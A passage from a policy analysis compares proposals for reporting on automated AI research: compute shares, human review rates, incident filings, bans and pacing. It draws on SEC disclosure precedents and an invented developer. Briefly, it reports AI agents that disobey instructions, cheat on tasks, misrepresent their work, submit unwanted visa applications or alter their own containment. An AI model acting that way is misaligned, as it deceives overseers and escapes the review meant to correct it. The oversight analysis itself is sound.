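Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Pachocki and Clark are senior figures at two of the companies that would have to file, and both support considering a requirement, though their signatures do not commit their employers. The reports would go to governments and third-party auditors and could cover three groups of information.

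One group of disclosures would help estimate the likelihood of an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven research compresses years of progress into months or less. This group includes how companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and agents. It also includes Pellam's split between 3 million and 24 million chip-hours, which would therefore be useful for much more than defining autonomous work.

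Chan and colleagues also want to know how much a shortage of computing power slows research. The limited data available suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. A filing could help show whether they must. For example, a company's typical experiment might use 10^22 FLOP when its largest run uses 10^26. If the largest run grows to 10^27 and experiments using 10^22 remain just as informative, computing power may be less of a limit than it seemed, but it may be a serious limit if useful experiments now need 10^23.

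Another group of metrics would help to detect the start of an explosion. It includes the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of progress, such as how quickly algorithms become more efficient. ARI's compute shares partly cover the fraction of contributions but don't cover pace. Without figures on pace, a regulator could see that agents were doing more of the research but not whether the research was moving faster. Public tests of released models could give a regulator some idea of pace, but they wouldn't cover a model that a company kept to itself.

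The last group concerns oversight. Companies would explain how they decide whether to use research systems more widely, where these systems take part in high-stakes decisions, and how people oversee them. They would also report incidents involving internal systems. The two proposals overlap most here, though ARI is more specific about what good oversight requires.

Chan and colleagues think stronger reporting and auditing duties are most justified for companies whose systems are at the frontier of research ability or exceed some meaningful threshold of it. They leave the threshold open and say policymakers will have to weigh important trade-offs. A rule based on the frontier would always cover the leading company, even if its systems were not very good at research, and could miss a slightly less advanced company that was just as dangerous. A fixed threshold avoids both problems, but the number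 of companies past it would grow each year. A regulator that already received basic filings from every large developer would be better able to set the threshold than one that had to start from public test scores.

Filings may also need to become more frequent. If *r*, the returns to research effort, stayed at the levels Chan and colleagues cite and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation. A quarterly filing would then cover as much progress as two and a half years bring at today's pace. ARI's regulator could shorten the interval, but a new rule can take months to write. It would be safer to write the rule now so that filings become monthly once a company's compute share passes a set level. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges.

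### What it would cost

Complaints about the burden of federal reporting predate these proposals. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), the technology think tank ITIF criticized the earlier plan for quarterly reports on large training runs. ITIF agreed that data would help the government understand the industry's abilities and vulnerabilities. But it thought that computing thresholds were a poor guide to risk and that the reporting duties could disproportionately burden open-source projects.

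ARI answers concerns about burden fairly well. Its spending test would exempt a volunteer project or a small start-up, whether or not it published its models. A large company that released its model weights would have to file, but its internal pipeline should be no harder to describe than a competitor's. If six companies met the tests, the government would receive 24 regular filings a year. The regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the Government Accountability Office would review it before then.

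ITIF's point about risk still applies to the coverage test, because a company that stayed below 10^26 FLOP would not have to file, no matter how much of its work it had automated.

Covered companies would probably do most of the work at the start. They would have to label each job on their chips by whether a person or an agent launched it, and record which outputs people examined. A company that already monitors its agents closely will have much of this information. A company that could not produce the figures would not know how much of its research ran without human involvement, which would be worth fixing even without a filing requirement. Estimating researcher-equivalent hours would take more judgement, which is another reason to keep those estimates as a supplement.

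Companies might benefit from filing. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly et al., 2025) predicts that standardized AI disclosures would build trust and speed up adoption, as financial disclosure standards helped securities markets. This is only a weak argument for ARI's filings, because the public would see so little of them, and the government would benefit more than companies would.

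### Activity and danger

A more serious objection is that the figures don't measure how much harm agents could cause. Pellam's agents used 70% of the computing for training data, but they may have spent most of it removing duplicates. Agents at another company might use only 3% of the computing but include one that can rewrite the code that decides which behaviour training rewards. A regulator who ranked the companies by these shares would put Pellam first, even though the other company's agents could do more harm.

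The proposers reply that the shares are only part of what they ask for. ARI would also require the oversight test, and safety frameworks with capability thresholds for automated research. Chan and colleagues would ask where agents take part in high-stakes decisions, and the answer should identify the agent with access to the reward code. The Noahpinion guest essay *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* likewise calls for more transparency about a company's progress toward automation and, separately, about its risk management and incidents.

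Compute shares and review rates can also say something about danger when a regulator reads them together. Suppose one in every 1,000 of Pellam's autonomous outputs contains a serious flaw, and that reviewers choose outputs at random and catch every flaw in the ones they examine:

> 145,000 outputs − 6,400 examined = 138,600 unexamined, with about 139 serious flaws
>
> 290,000 outputs − 6,400 examined = 283,600 unexamined, with about 284 serious flaws

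If Pellam doubles its autonomous work and hires no more reviewers, about twice as many flaws get through. More activity can therefore matter even when the agents get no more capable, although this example doesn't measure risk, because the real rate of flaws is unknown and some would do no damage. The concern is realistic because, as Chan and colleagues point out, current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

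One could accept all this and still prefer to make only the information on risk compulsory. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, takes roughly this position. This approach would put the legal duty on the facts closest to harm, but incident reports cover only what somebody has noticed.

Between May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, according to a New York Times report that MeriTalk cites. Officials could learn about those applications from an incident report, but to guess how many similar cases nobody had noticed, they would also need to know how much of the agents' work people examined.

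## Voluntary reporting, and limits in place of reporting

Some people who worry about automated AI research do not want mandatory reporting to be the main response. IFP and the sponsors of a bipartisan House bill want companies to share figures on automation voluntarily. Representative Ro Khanna, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want the law to stop some kinds of development, because a company can report a danger and still continue. Both groups accept some reporting requirements, and limits on development would not work unless governments received a lot of information.

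### The case for publishing by choice

IFP would like companies to publish general findings about how AI improves, scores on AI research tasks, and figures on their own automation. The automation figures would include how much computing goes to AI-designed experiments, how often people review each type of task, and how far internal models outperform released ones. Much of this overlaps with ARI's filings. The main differences are that it would be public and voluntary.

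AI companies have been this open before. OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020, and Google published detailed research in 2022 on how computing power and data affect a model's abilities. IFP wants employees to press their leaders to restore that norm, with help from industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. Restoring it may be harder now, because an efficient research pipeline is probably one of the most valuable things a laboratory owns.

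IFP says little about why the law should not require these figures, but its reasons seem to come from its tests for any near-term policy. Among other things, a measure should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, impose little burden if the feared risks never appear, and avoid creating a regulator that someone could misuse. Automation figures do poorly on the test of harm because they measure activity, not danger. Incident reports and risk-management plans do better, and IFP would make both compulsory. It would also require companies to publish the documents describing how they train their models to behave.

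IFP also supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025 that would protect employees who report security flaws, lawbreaking or dangers to the public. The bill could protect an engineer who told officials that nobody was checking her company's agents, if she thought this was dangerous, but it probably wouldn't protect her for pointing out a misleading figure in a voluntary report.

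Some of IFP's own premises support a mandate. IFP finds that companies release most of this information in a limited form or not at all, and argues that the public interest in a company's automation is "extraordinary" and outweighs commercial secrecy. If that is right, it is hard to see why the company should have the final say over what it publishes. Voluntary publication could also fail another of IFP's tests, that a policy should not put cautious companies at a disadvantage. A company that admitted reviewing only 4% of its agents' work would face awkward questions, while a rival that reviewed 1% and published nothing would not.

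Congress could fix part of this without abandoning IFP's principle. IFP lists the frequency of human review among the automation figures it would leave voluntary, but review is also one of the main ways a company manages risk. A law could require companies to report review rates as risk-management information and keep the reporting of compute shares voluntary. Pellam, the invented developer, would then have to disclose that human review of changes to its training code and main runs had fallen from 50% to 5%.

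### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced this bill at the end of August 2026. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists it as H.R. 10180 and gives its status as introduced. Like the other House bills, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

The bill works through agreements that companies are free to refuse. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that contains CAISI, can sign a memorandum of understanding with a developer to test a model before deployment. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), the NIST Director could sign one only on two conditions:

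- The developer must agree to disclose, on request, how far AI carried out or helped with the research and development behind the model. The Director could ask for any measure the developer already keeps, an estimate of how much of this use of AI had no human review, and the method behind the estimate.
- The tests must cover the model's own ability to do AI research and development, or help with it, autonomously.

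NIST would use the answers and other information to assess trends. The text gives these tasks to the Director, but *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes them as CAISI's work.

If Pellam asked for a test, CAISI could request its records of autonomous chip-hours and its estimate that nobody had examined about 96% of its agents' outputs. CAISI could request the same information if agents did only 2% of the work, because the bill sets no automation threshold. A company that kept no records could more easily resist, because the bill lets the Director request an estimate but does not clearly require a company to produce one it has never made.

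Harrigan wants participation to be voluntary so that the government can track automation "without putting new mandates on American companies" or hindering innovation, according to his office's *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026). Whitesides puts more weight on the danger. He says Washington is "essentially flying blind" on how fast people are handing AI development to machines, MeriTalk reports. A voluntary bill was perhaps the most that both could support.

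The bill's prohibition applies to the Director, so if a developer will not discuss its pipeline, NIST cannot make a new agreement to test the model for anything, including whether it can help with cyberattacks or weapons. The developer with the most embarrassing answer also has the most reason to refuse. Congress could instead let NIST test the model and publish the fact that the developer declined to answer.

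The timing of the bill's questions is another weakness. Whitesides' office points out that the public does not always see a laboratory's most advanced systems, but the questions arise only when a company agrees to a test before deployment. If "deployment" means release, a company could keep its best research model internal and never be asked them. CAISI might still learn about that model indirectly, because a company that honestly described how it built a released model would have to mention the work the unreleased model did.

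### The White House accord

The Trump administration has mostly relied on voluntary measures. A June executive order created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In late September, executives of leading AI companies signed a White House accord on safety principles that Trump described as "morally binding" (MeriTalk, 2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, an Associated Press report from that month, says the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might learn how much of a company's research runs without people, but these commitments do not clearly require anyone to report this to the government.

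House Speaker Mike Johnson also hopes that any guardrails will be voluntary. He says Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology to understand it, and Trump expects the companies to police each other, according to Common Dreams. Johnson's argument is reasonable against detailed rules, since legislators would struggle to choose the right measurements for a pipeline, but it is weaker against reporting, which would give Congress some of the knowledge it lacks. Companies are also badly placed to police each other's pipelines because they keep the details secret from rivals.

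Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, may recommend making incident reports mandatory. In October, Clayton cited incomplete visa applications submitted by Anthropic's agents as an example of why the task force was considering this. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks into websites. He also wanted candid exchanges with companies that would keep the government informed without holding back development.

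### Why a report could come too late

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide that they must. He starts from the point that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, which a government can find and monitor, while running the finished model takes only a few.

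Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because training creates many copies on many chips and a developer cannot prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, so a copy could fit on a single disk.

Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to prevent the training of "catastrophically dangerous" models. His definition includes models that could cause a catastrophe directly and those that "can substantially aid in the development of directly harmful systems", so a research model could qualify without being able to hurt anyone itself. Such a model would also make other controls less effective. For example, a government could track the fairly small number of people who can advance the frontier and interview them about their work, but that would do little good once AI could do the same research.

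This definition covers an ordinary pipeline only if its models help "substantially" and the systems they help to build are dangerous. Barnett would let people keep running today's models, which he doesn't consider catastrophically dangerous, so he presumably thinks the definition doesn't yet cover current pipelines, though that might change with the next model.

Suppose that on 10 January Pellam finishes training a model that can run its research without people. Its filing for January to March arrives on 30 April, accurate and on time, but 110 days after training ended. An early filing within four business days would also come after training. Pellam's previous filings would have shown its automation rising, but Barnett doubts that anyone could tell from such evidence how close the company was to the danger point. Nobody yet knows how to measure whether a system can set off dangerous AI development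 by itself. He concludes that governments should act before they have clear signals.

The same argument could have justified acting five years ago, and it could justify acting at almost any time in future. Barnett answers that the first steps would impose a fairly small burden. He recommends tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, and developing ways to check what chips are doing, none of which would halt AI development. Although he rejects waiting for alarming reports before preparing to act, he also calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, with particular attention to automated research. He describes these as a minimum. Further options include resident inspectors, like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and interviews with staff.

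### What the proposed limits would cover

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Introduced in September as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 and sent to committee | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI development |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Announced in September; apparently not introduced | A ban on self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves |
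| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Introduced in July as H.R. 9917; in committee | A government power to order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |

Sanders and Casar think companies already recognize the dangers and are racing ahead anyway. If so, more information alone would not change much. Some people inside the industry agree, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group who endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

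The sponsors' announcement, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that surpasses people's mental abilities in most fields, or that could destroy humanity or take away its power. An ordinary automated pipeline meets neither criterion. Its agents may be better than people at writing training code without being better at most other things, and launching thousands of experiments doesn't give them the ability to disempower humanity.

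The sponsors' earlier definition was wider. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that could do coding, data analysis and report writing as well as a company's staff might have qualified.

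The temporary pause would affect pipelines much more. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Casar says the bill would halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", but a computation threshold can do that only by stopping large runs of every kind. If Pellam's next main run reached the threshold, it would have to stop, and so would an equally large run that people controlled by hand.

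Smaller experiments might continue during a pause. The company that ran 5,000 experiments used 10^22 FLOP for each, a thousandth of the bill's threshold. It could perhaps still use models already on the market to run thousands more and look for ways to train with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the fastest rate, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need only about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP a year later.

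The department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year, but an efficient model could appear before the next adjustment. To address this, Barnett would restrict some of the research itself. The Standard reports that the bill would restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, which might have a similar effect. This could cover nearly every good coding model if any useful contribution counted, but it might cover nothing that exists if a model had to design most of a superintelligent system.

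Khanna's proposal targets the automation of AI research more directly. According to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), it would ban models that "recursively self-improve" and models that, without human involvement, alter their own main goals or the controls that contain them or shut them down. A new agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to it.

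The bill could ban Pellam's pipeline and those at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google if recursive self-improvement is defined loosely, as AI speeding up the development of better AI. Khanna seems to mean something narrower. IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports that, in a television interview just before he announced the bill, he described self-improving AI as "AI that isn't being trained anymore by human beings" and said that nobody could build it yet. Under that definition, the ban would cover none of today's pipelines.

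A company could easily stay outside it. If an engineer presses a button to start each training run, a human is arguably still training the model, even if agents chose the data, wrote the code and will judge the result. It is also unclear whether a model improves itself when it builds a successor with different weights. The words about containment, however, could cover routine maintenance. An agent that repairs a faulty setting in its own test environment, without anyone telling it to, has changed its own containment.

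The licensing rule would avoid most of these problems, since a company would need permission to train a model whether or not agents did the work. It would also give the agency information, because the agency could refuse a licence until the company explained its pipeline. But according to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, so the current administration is unlikely to support the rule.

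The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower than the bans. The Department of Homeland Security would receive incident reports within 15 days and could then order a company to slow or shut down a system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others. It would therefore not apply to a research model that a company kept for itself. Representative Ted Lieu, its lead sponsor, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

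The bans have little chance in the current Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari, who helped introduce the House version of the Sanders and Casar bill, wants a pause to be the Democrats' top priority from day one. In December, Khanna again called for a global pause on self-improving AI and for mandatory auditing, both as parts of a treaty with China, but conceded that a full treaty was not close while Trump was president, according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*.

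### Pacing that begins at a threshold

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. IFP found the word "pacing" too vague and proposed a conditional version. It would start with careful analysis to identify which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks and to set thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would get incentives to move staff and computing power out of the risky research.

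Those resources could go to serving customers and developing new applications, or to research on safer models and on protecting society from their misuse. Suppose Pellam exceeds a threshold for autonomous experiments and agrees to move 9 million of the 27 million autonomous chip-hours it uses for those experiments to other work. It might use 5 million to serve customers and 4 million for safety research. Pellam would still use 200 million chip-hours a quarter, but its agents would have a third less computing power for experiments.

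IFP thinks capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today. The aim would be to prevent daily jumps as large as the one that came with Claude Mythos. IFP also worries that without a plan, a frightened public might demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres. It wants CAISI to write guidelines now on thresholds, human oversight and the division of resources, but does not think automation has gone far enough to justify using them.

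This scheme would be difficult to run on voluntary figures. A company loses little by publishing its automation share when the figure has no consequences. If publishing it could mean losing 9 million chip-hours, the company would have a reason to stop publishing or to change what it counted as an autonomous experiment. IFP partly addresses this by proposing that CAISI place staff inside companies and help develop technology to verify how they use their chips. But without a legal right to the records, those staff would see only what a company chose to show them. If a threshold has real consequences, companies probably need to be required to report the measurement behind it.

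Companies could also relabel some of their work as safety research. A method that makes agents more reliable may make them both safer and better at research, so Pellam could count it as safety research while its pipeline got faster. The guidelines would need to classify projects by their likely effects as well as their names.

### What evidence could change these views

IFP's preference for voluntary figures would be hard to defend if companies stopped publishing them when the results became awkward. The case for it would also be weaker if an investigation found that a company had published false review rates and no outsider could tell. A clear speedup in Epoch AI's independent measurements would also weaken the case, because IFP is partly concerned about the burden of acting against a danger that may never appear.

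Whitesides and Harrigan would find it most useful to see how companies responded to the new testing agreements. If most signed and answered the questions, a mandate would add little. If one or two leading developers refused, or offered released models for testing while using a much better internal model for their research, voluntary participation would have failed in the cases that mattered most.

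The administration seems to respond mainly to incidents. If a company kept quiet for weeks after learning that its agents had broken into a government system, Clayton would have a stronger case for mandatory incident reports. The case for regular filings on automation would be stronger only if an investigation found that the company had let people stop checking the agents' work.

Supporters of limits already want disclosure to be compulsory, so the question for them is whether it could ever be enough. Reporting would look more adequate if a government used a report to stop a dangerous training run before the model was finished. Barnett's reason for acting early would also be much weaker if researchers could predict months in advance when a company's models would be able to do research alone. To test such predictions, they would need several years of comparable figures from more than one company.

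## Reporting rules borrowed from other sectors

ARI models its quarterly and early filings on two forms from US securities law. Other writers on AI have borrowed from banking, aviation, nuclear arms control and biological safety. Some of these rules have been in force for decades, so they offer evidence about how companies behave once they have to report. But most cover things that people already knew how to count or recognize, such as cash, a broken engine part or a kilogram of plutonium.

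### The two securities forms

Companies listed on US stock exchanges file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. After each of the first three quarters, they also file Form 10-Q, which contains financial statements and a written discussion. Form 10-Q is due 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends, depending on the type of company, according to O'Melveny's *SEC Proposes Rule Allowing Semiannual Reporting* (2026). Quarterly reporting has been mandatory since 1970, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC proposes amendments to permit optional semiannual reporting* (2026).

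Form 8-K covers important events between these reports and is usually due within four business days. Strauss and colleagues point out that some events, such as a bankruptcy, always require the form, while others require it only if the company judges them material.

ARI copied the SEC's quarterly schedule and four-business-day deadline but changed most of the rest. SEC filings are public, while ARI would keep most automation filings confidential and have the government publish a yearly report that combines them. A 10-Q also relies on accounting standards that define how every company counts its revenue. ARI's regulator would have to write the equivalent rules for autonomous work.

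The change in audience matters because investors put pressure on companies that regulators can't easily reproduce. An investor who dislikes a figure in a 10-Q can sell the shares. Strauss and colleagues rely on this pressure, expecting disclosure to make it cheaper for companies that manage AI well to raise money. Investor pressure would hardly affect the companies in ARI's scheme, because investors would not see most of the figures.

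### What "material" means

In *TSC v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if reasonable investors would be substantially likely to find it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it added that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. Suppose a company that earns $400 million a year faces two possible losses:

> 2% chance of losing $3 billion: 0.02 × $3 billion = $60 million
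>
> 60% chance of losing $1 million: 0.6 × $1 million = $600,000

Of the two losses, probably only the unlikely one is material. Courts do not apply this arithmetic mechanically, but it shows why a company can't ignore a danger just because it is unlikely.

Strauss and colleagues observe that people who study AI risk also weigh probability against size. With automated research, though, neither number is known well enough for the test to give an answer. Suppose that Pellam, the invented developer, lets agents change its training code without human review, and that this could conceivably lead to a disaster costing $100 billion. One expert puts the chance at one in a million and another at one in a thousand:

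> 0.000001 × $100 billion = $100,000
>
> 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

The experts' figures differ by a factor of a thousand, and Pellam could defend either one. Most of the damage would also fall on people who own no Pellam shares. A reasonable investor would care about those people's losses only to the extent that they led to lawsuits, fines or lost customers for Pellam, and a company can't lose more than it owns. The same investor might welcome the news that Pellam needed fewer reviewers.

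ARI could replace the reasonable investor with a reasonable regulator. That would bring the public's losses into the test but make it less precise. Investors mostly want to know how an event affects the value of their shares. A regulator might want information for reasons of public safety, national security or employment, so almost any change in automation would probably interest some reasonable official. A numerical threshold set by regulation, such as a rise of ten percentage points in the autonomous share of computing, would avoid having to decide what a reasonable regulator would want to know. ARI's early filing would then work like the bankruptcy item on Form 8-K, which leaves the company little to judge.

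### When the four days start

In July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that added Item 1.05, on cybersecurity incidents, to Form 8-K. The rule took effect that December. Within four business days of determining that an incident is material, a company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the business. The company must make that determination without unreasonable delay.

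ARI starts its four days earlier, when a company discovers a material shift in automation. Pellam made its change in code review on 3 May and noticed it on 20 May, so under ARI it would have until Wednesday 26 May to report it. Under the SEC's rule, Pellam's lawyers and managers would first decide whether the change was material. If they decided on Wednesday 2 June that it was, the filing would be due on Tuesday 8 June, 13 days after ARI's deadline and 36 days after the change.

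In practice the difference could be smaller. ARI's clock starts when a company discovers a *material* shift, and Pellam could argue that it discovered a shift on 20 May but did not know it was material until 2 June. ARI could prevent this argument by defining "material" numerically, or by starting the clock when anyone at the company has the figures needed to calculate the shift.

The SEC's later start makes sense because a company that finds an intruder in its network may not know for days what the intruder took, and investors could lose money by trading on a wrong first guess. Automation filings would mostly contain measurements of the company's own work, so there would be less to investigate. Most of the filing would also be confidential, so an early mistake would do less damage. ARI's earlier clock therefore seems right for its purpose.

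### How companies have used the cyber item

By February 2025, 26 companies had reported an incident under the new item, according to Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the first year. Seven of them identified a material impact in their first filing, and two more did so in an amendment. The other 17 reported no material impact, although the item is for material incidents.

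The SEC's staff thought companies were filing too readily. In a May 2024 statement, the head of its corporate finance division asked them to use the form's voluntary Item 8.01 instead for incidents that were not material or that they had not finished assessing. Companies followed the advice. Debevoise counted 17 that used the mandatory item before the statement and nine that used it between the statement and the end of 2024. During 2024, six companies used the voluntary item before the statement and 28 used it after. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found a similar pattern, with 26 companies using the voluntary item since April 2024 and 15 using the mandatory one.

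Filings under the mandatory item seem to have become rare since then. ComplianceHub (2026), a compliance blog, cites a later Debevoise count from May 2026, which found that 29 companies had used the mandatory item and 50 the voluntary one, with five using both. If Debevoise counted in the same way both times, only three more companies filed under the mandatory item in 15 months. About 0.6% of the roughly 4,700 companies on US exchanges had therefore reported a material cyber incident in almost two and a half years.

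Nobody outside the companies can tell how many incidents that figure leaves out. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found far fewer filings than one might have expected given the rise in ransomware and other attacks. Perhaps few attacks were serious enough to matter to investors in a large company. Companies may also have been reluctant to find an incident material, since that finding creates the duty to file. A regulator of frontier AI would have only about six companies to follow, so it could ask each silent company why it had filed nothing, which the SEC could not easily do with thousands.

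Those that did file were fairly quick, taking a median of 4.5 business days from detecting the incident. Nearly half filed within four, although the filing deadline did not start running until they had made their finding. The average was 7.88 business days because a few took much longer. These figures exclude companies that decided their incident did not belong under the item, so they don't show how long those decisions took.

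The filings often lacked detail. Bloomberg Law judged that companies gave little more than the minimum. Greenberg Traurig found more detail in recent filings, especially those under the mandatory item. Both could be right if early filings were sparse and later ones improved. Half of the 26 companies in the Debevoise review later amended their reports, some to name the kind of data attackers had taken, which they may have learned only after the deadline.

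A filing by the telephone company AT&T shows what can go wrong with a test based on impact. In July 2024, AT&T reported under the mandatory item that hackers had stolen records of calls and texts for nearly all its customers, though it had not yet determined whether the theft was likely to affect its finances materially. The SEC's staff questioned its use of that item and asked for more detail about the stolen data, the customers and the likely consequences. The staff later rejected AT&T's view that an incident could be material without having any material impact to report.

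That view makes more sense for automated research. A company could give agents control of its training code months before the change had any measurable effect, and a regulator would certainly want to know about it. ARI's early filing avoids this problem because companies report measurements of the change itself, not its consequences. The SEC's experience with unnecessary filings also suggests giving AI companies a separate, voluntary form for changes they can't yet classify. Otherwise they might file everything under the mandatory heading or wait until they were certain.

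The SEC has penalized companies for misleading cyber disclosures. It had not done so under the new item when Debevoise wrote, and ComplianceHub knew of no such case by May 2026. The most useful example is the bank Flagstar, which suffered a cyberattack in January 2021 and reported on 25 January that it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information. According to the SEC, Flagstar had learned the day before that the attackers had taken names, account numbers and other sensitive data. Flagstar corrected the filing on 9 February. In December 2024 it paid $3.5 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

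The people who decided what Flagstar disclosed had received regular updates about the attack, but the SEC found that the bank's procedures did not say which factors made an incident material, who should decide, or how to record the decision. Pellam had a comparable gap on 3 May, when its engineers knew that people were no longer reviewing most code changes but its filing staff did not know. An AI rule could require companies to name one person who must be told of any change in who approves agents' work.

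Strauss and colleagues think the cyber rule has worked, because companies now disclose incidents faster and in a more comparable form, and appear to be spending more on the problem. They partly credit SEC guidance from 2011, which told companies what to discuss years before the rule became binding. The filing figures support the claim about speed better than the one about spending. They also show that a rule can produce prompt reports from a few companies but reveal very little about the rest.

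Some companies want to abolish the item. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) lists letters from a bank, a manufacturers' association and a group of consumer organizations about a petition to rescind it. The legal blog Free Writings & Perspectives summarizes the case financial industry associations made for rescission in 2026. The associations argue that the item leads companies to disclose too early, when they have little useful to tell investors, and that investors can then sue over an incomplete report. If the SEC keeps the item, they want a narrower definition of an incident. This argument is much weaker against a confidential filing, since shareholders can't sue over a report they never see. But it suggests that ARI's public summaries should come some time after the confidential filings.

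### An AI item on Form 8-K

In October 2025 Strauss and colleagues proposed that the SEC issue guidance on which AI events are material, then add an AI incident item to Form 8-K and a permanent AI section to the annual report. Their examples of incidents include a model that misprices loans, an error that requires a company to compensate its customers, and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on.

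One study provides evidence that companies rarely volunteer this sort of news. It covered 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025, and used a small OpenAI model to classify their tone. Of the filings with enough text to classify, 4,952 were positive, 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral. Most concerned commercial matters such as licences and partnerships, and few mentioned safety. The model's classifications are a rough measure of tone, but positive filings outnumbered negative ones by so much that a moderate error rate would not change the overall result.

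An AI item would still be a poor way to learn about automated pipelines. Strauss and colleagues say that a model change or failure should trigger a filing only if it has a meaningful effect on operations, customers, legal compliance or financial results. Pellam's new approval procedure would not qualify on the day it began. It might qualify months later, if a flaw that a human reviewer would have caught took down a product.

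The proposed annual section looks more useful. A company would have to explain how it uses AI in its operations, who oversees that use and what controls it has. If Pellam answered honestly, it would mention that agents write most of its training code and that a second model approves most of the changes. But the section would appear only once a year, and Pellam could describe the arrangement in a sentence without giving any figures. Strauss and colleagues cite research which found that several large companies already discuss AI risks only in standard phrases.

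The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee made a similar suggestion in December 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the committee wanted companies to define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and disclose its material effects on internal operations separately from its effects on customers. The committee cited figures showing that 60% of S&P 500 companies see AI as a material risk, but only 15% disclose anything about board oversight.

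The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, was unenthusiastic about the recommendation and urged the agency to "resist the temptation to adopt prescriptive disclosure requirements" for every new development that affects a business. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought the SEC was unlikely to act on it. Atkins's objection is reasonable for an ordinary company that buys a chatbot, since existing rules already require it to disclose material facts. It is less convincing for a company whose main business is building AI, because how it does research may be among the most important facts about it.

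Securities disclosure rules also apply fully only to companies that have had to register with the SEC. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when Strauss and colleagues wrote, so neither owed regular reports. Large companies used to have to register once they had 500 shareholders of record. The 2012 JOBS Act raised that threshold to 2,000, or 500 who do not meet the SEC's tests of wealth or income. Employees who received shares as pay do not count, and a fund that pools many people's money can count as one shareholder.

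A hypothetical laboratory might have 400 direct investors, 3,000 employees with shares and ten funds with 200 members each. At least 5,400 people would have a stake in it, but the count would be 410, because each fund counts as one holder and the employees are excluded. Strauss and colleagues would count each fund's members individually, for a total of 2,400, which is over the limit even without the employees. They would also cap private fundraising, for instance at $1 billion over a company's life or at 250 shareholders. These changes would cover a laboratory with enormous investment and little revenue, which the state laws' heavier duties miss. Only the fundraising cap might cover a laboratory with a few very rich owners.

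### The move to half-yearly reports

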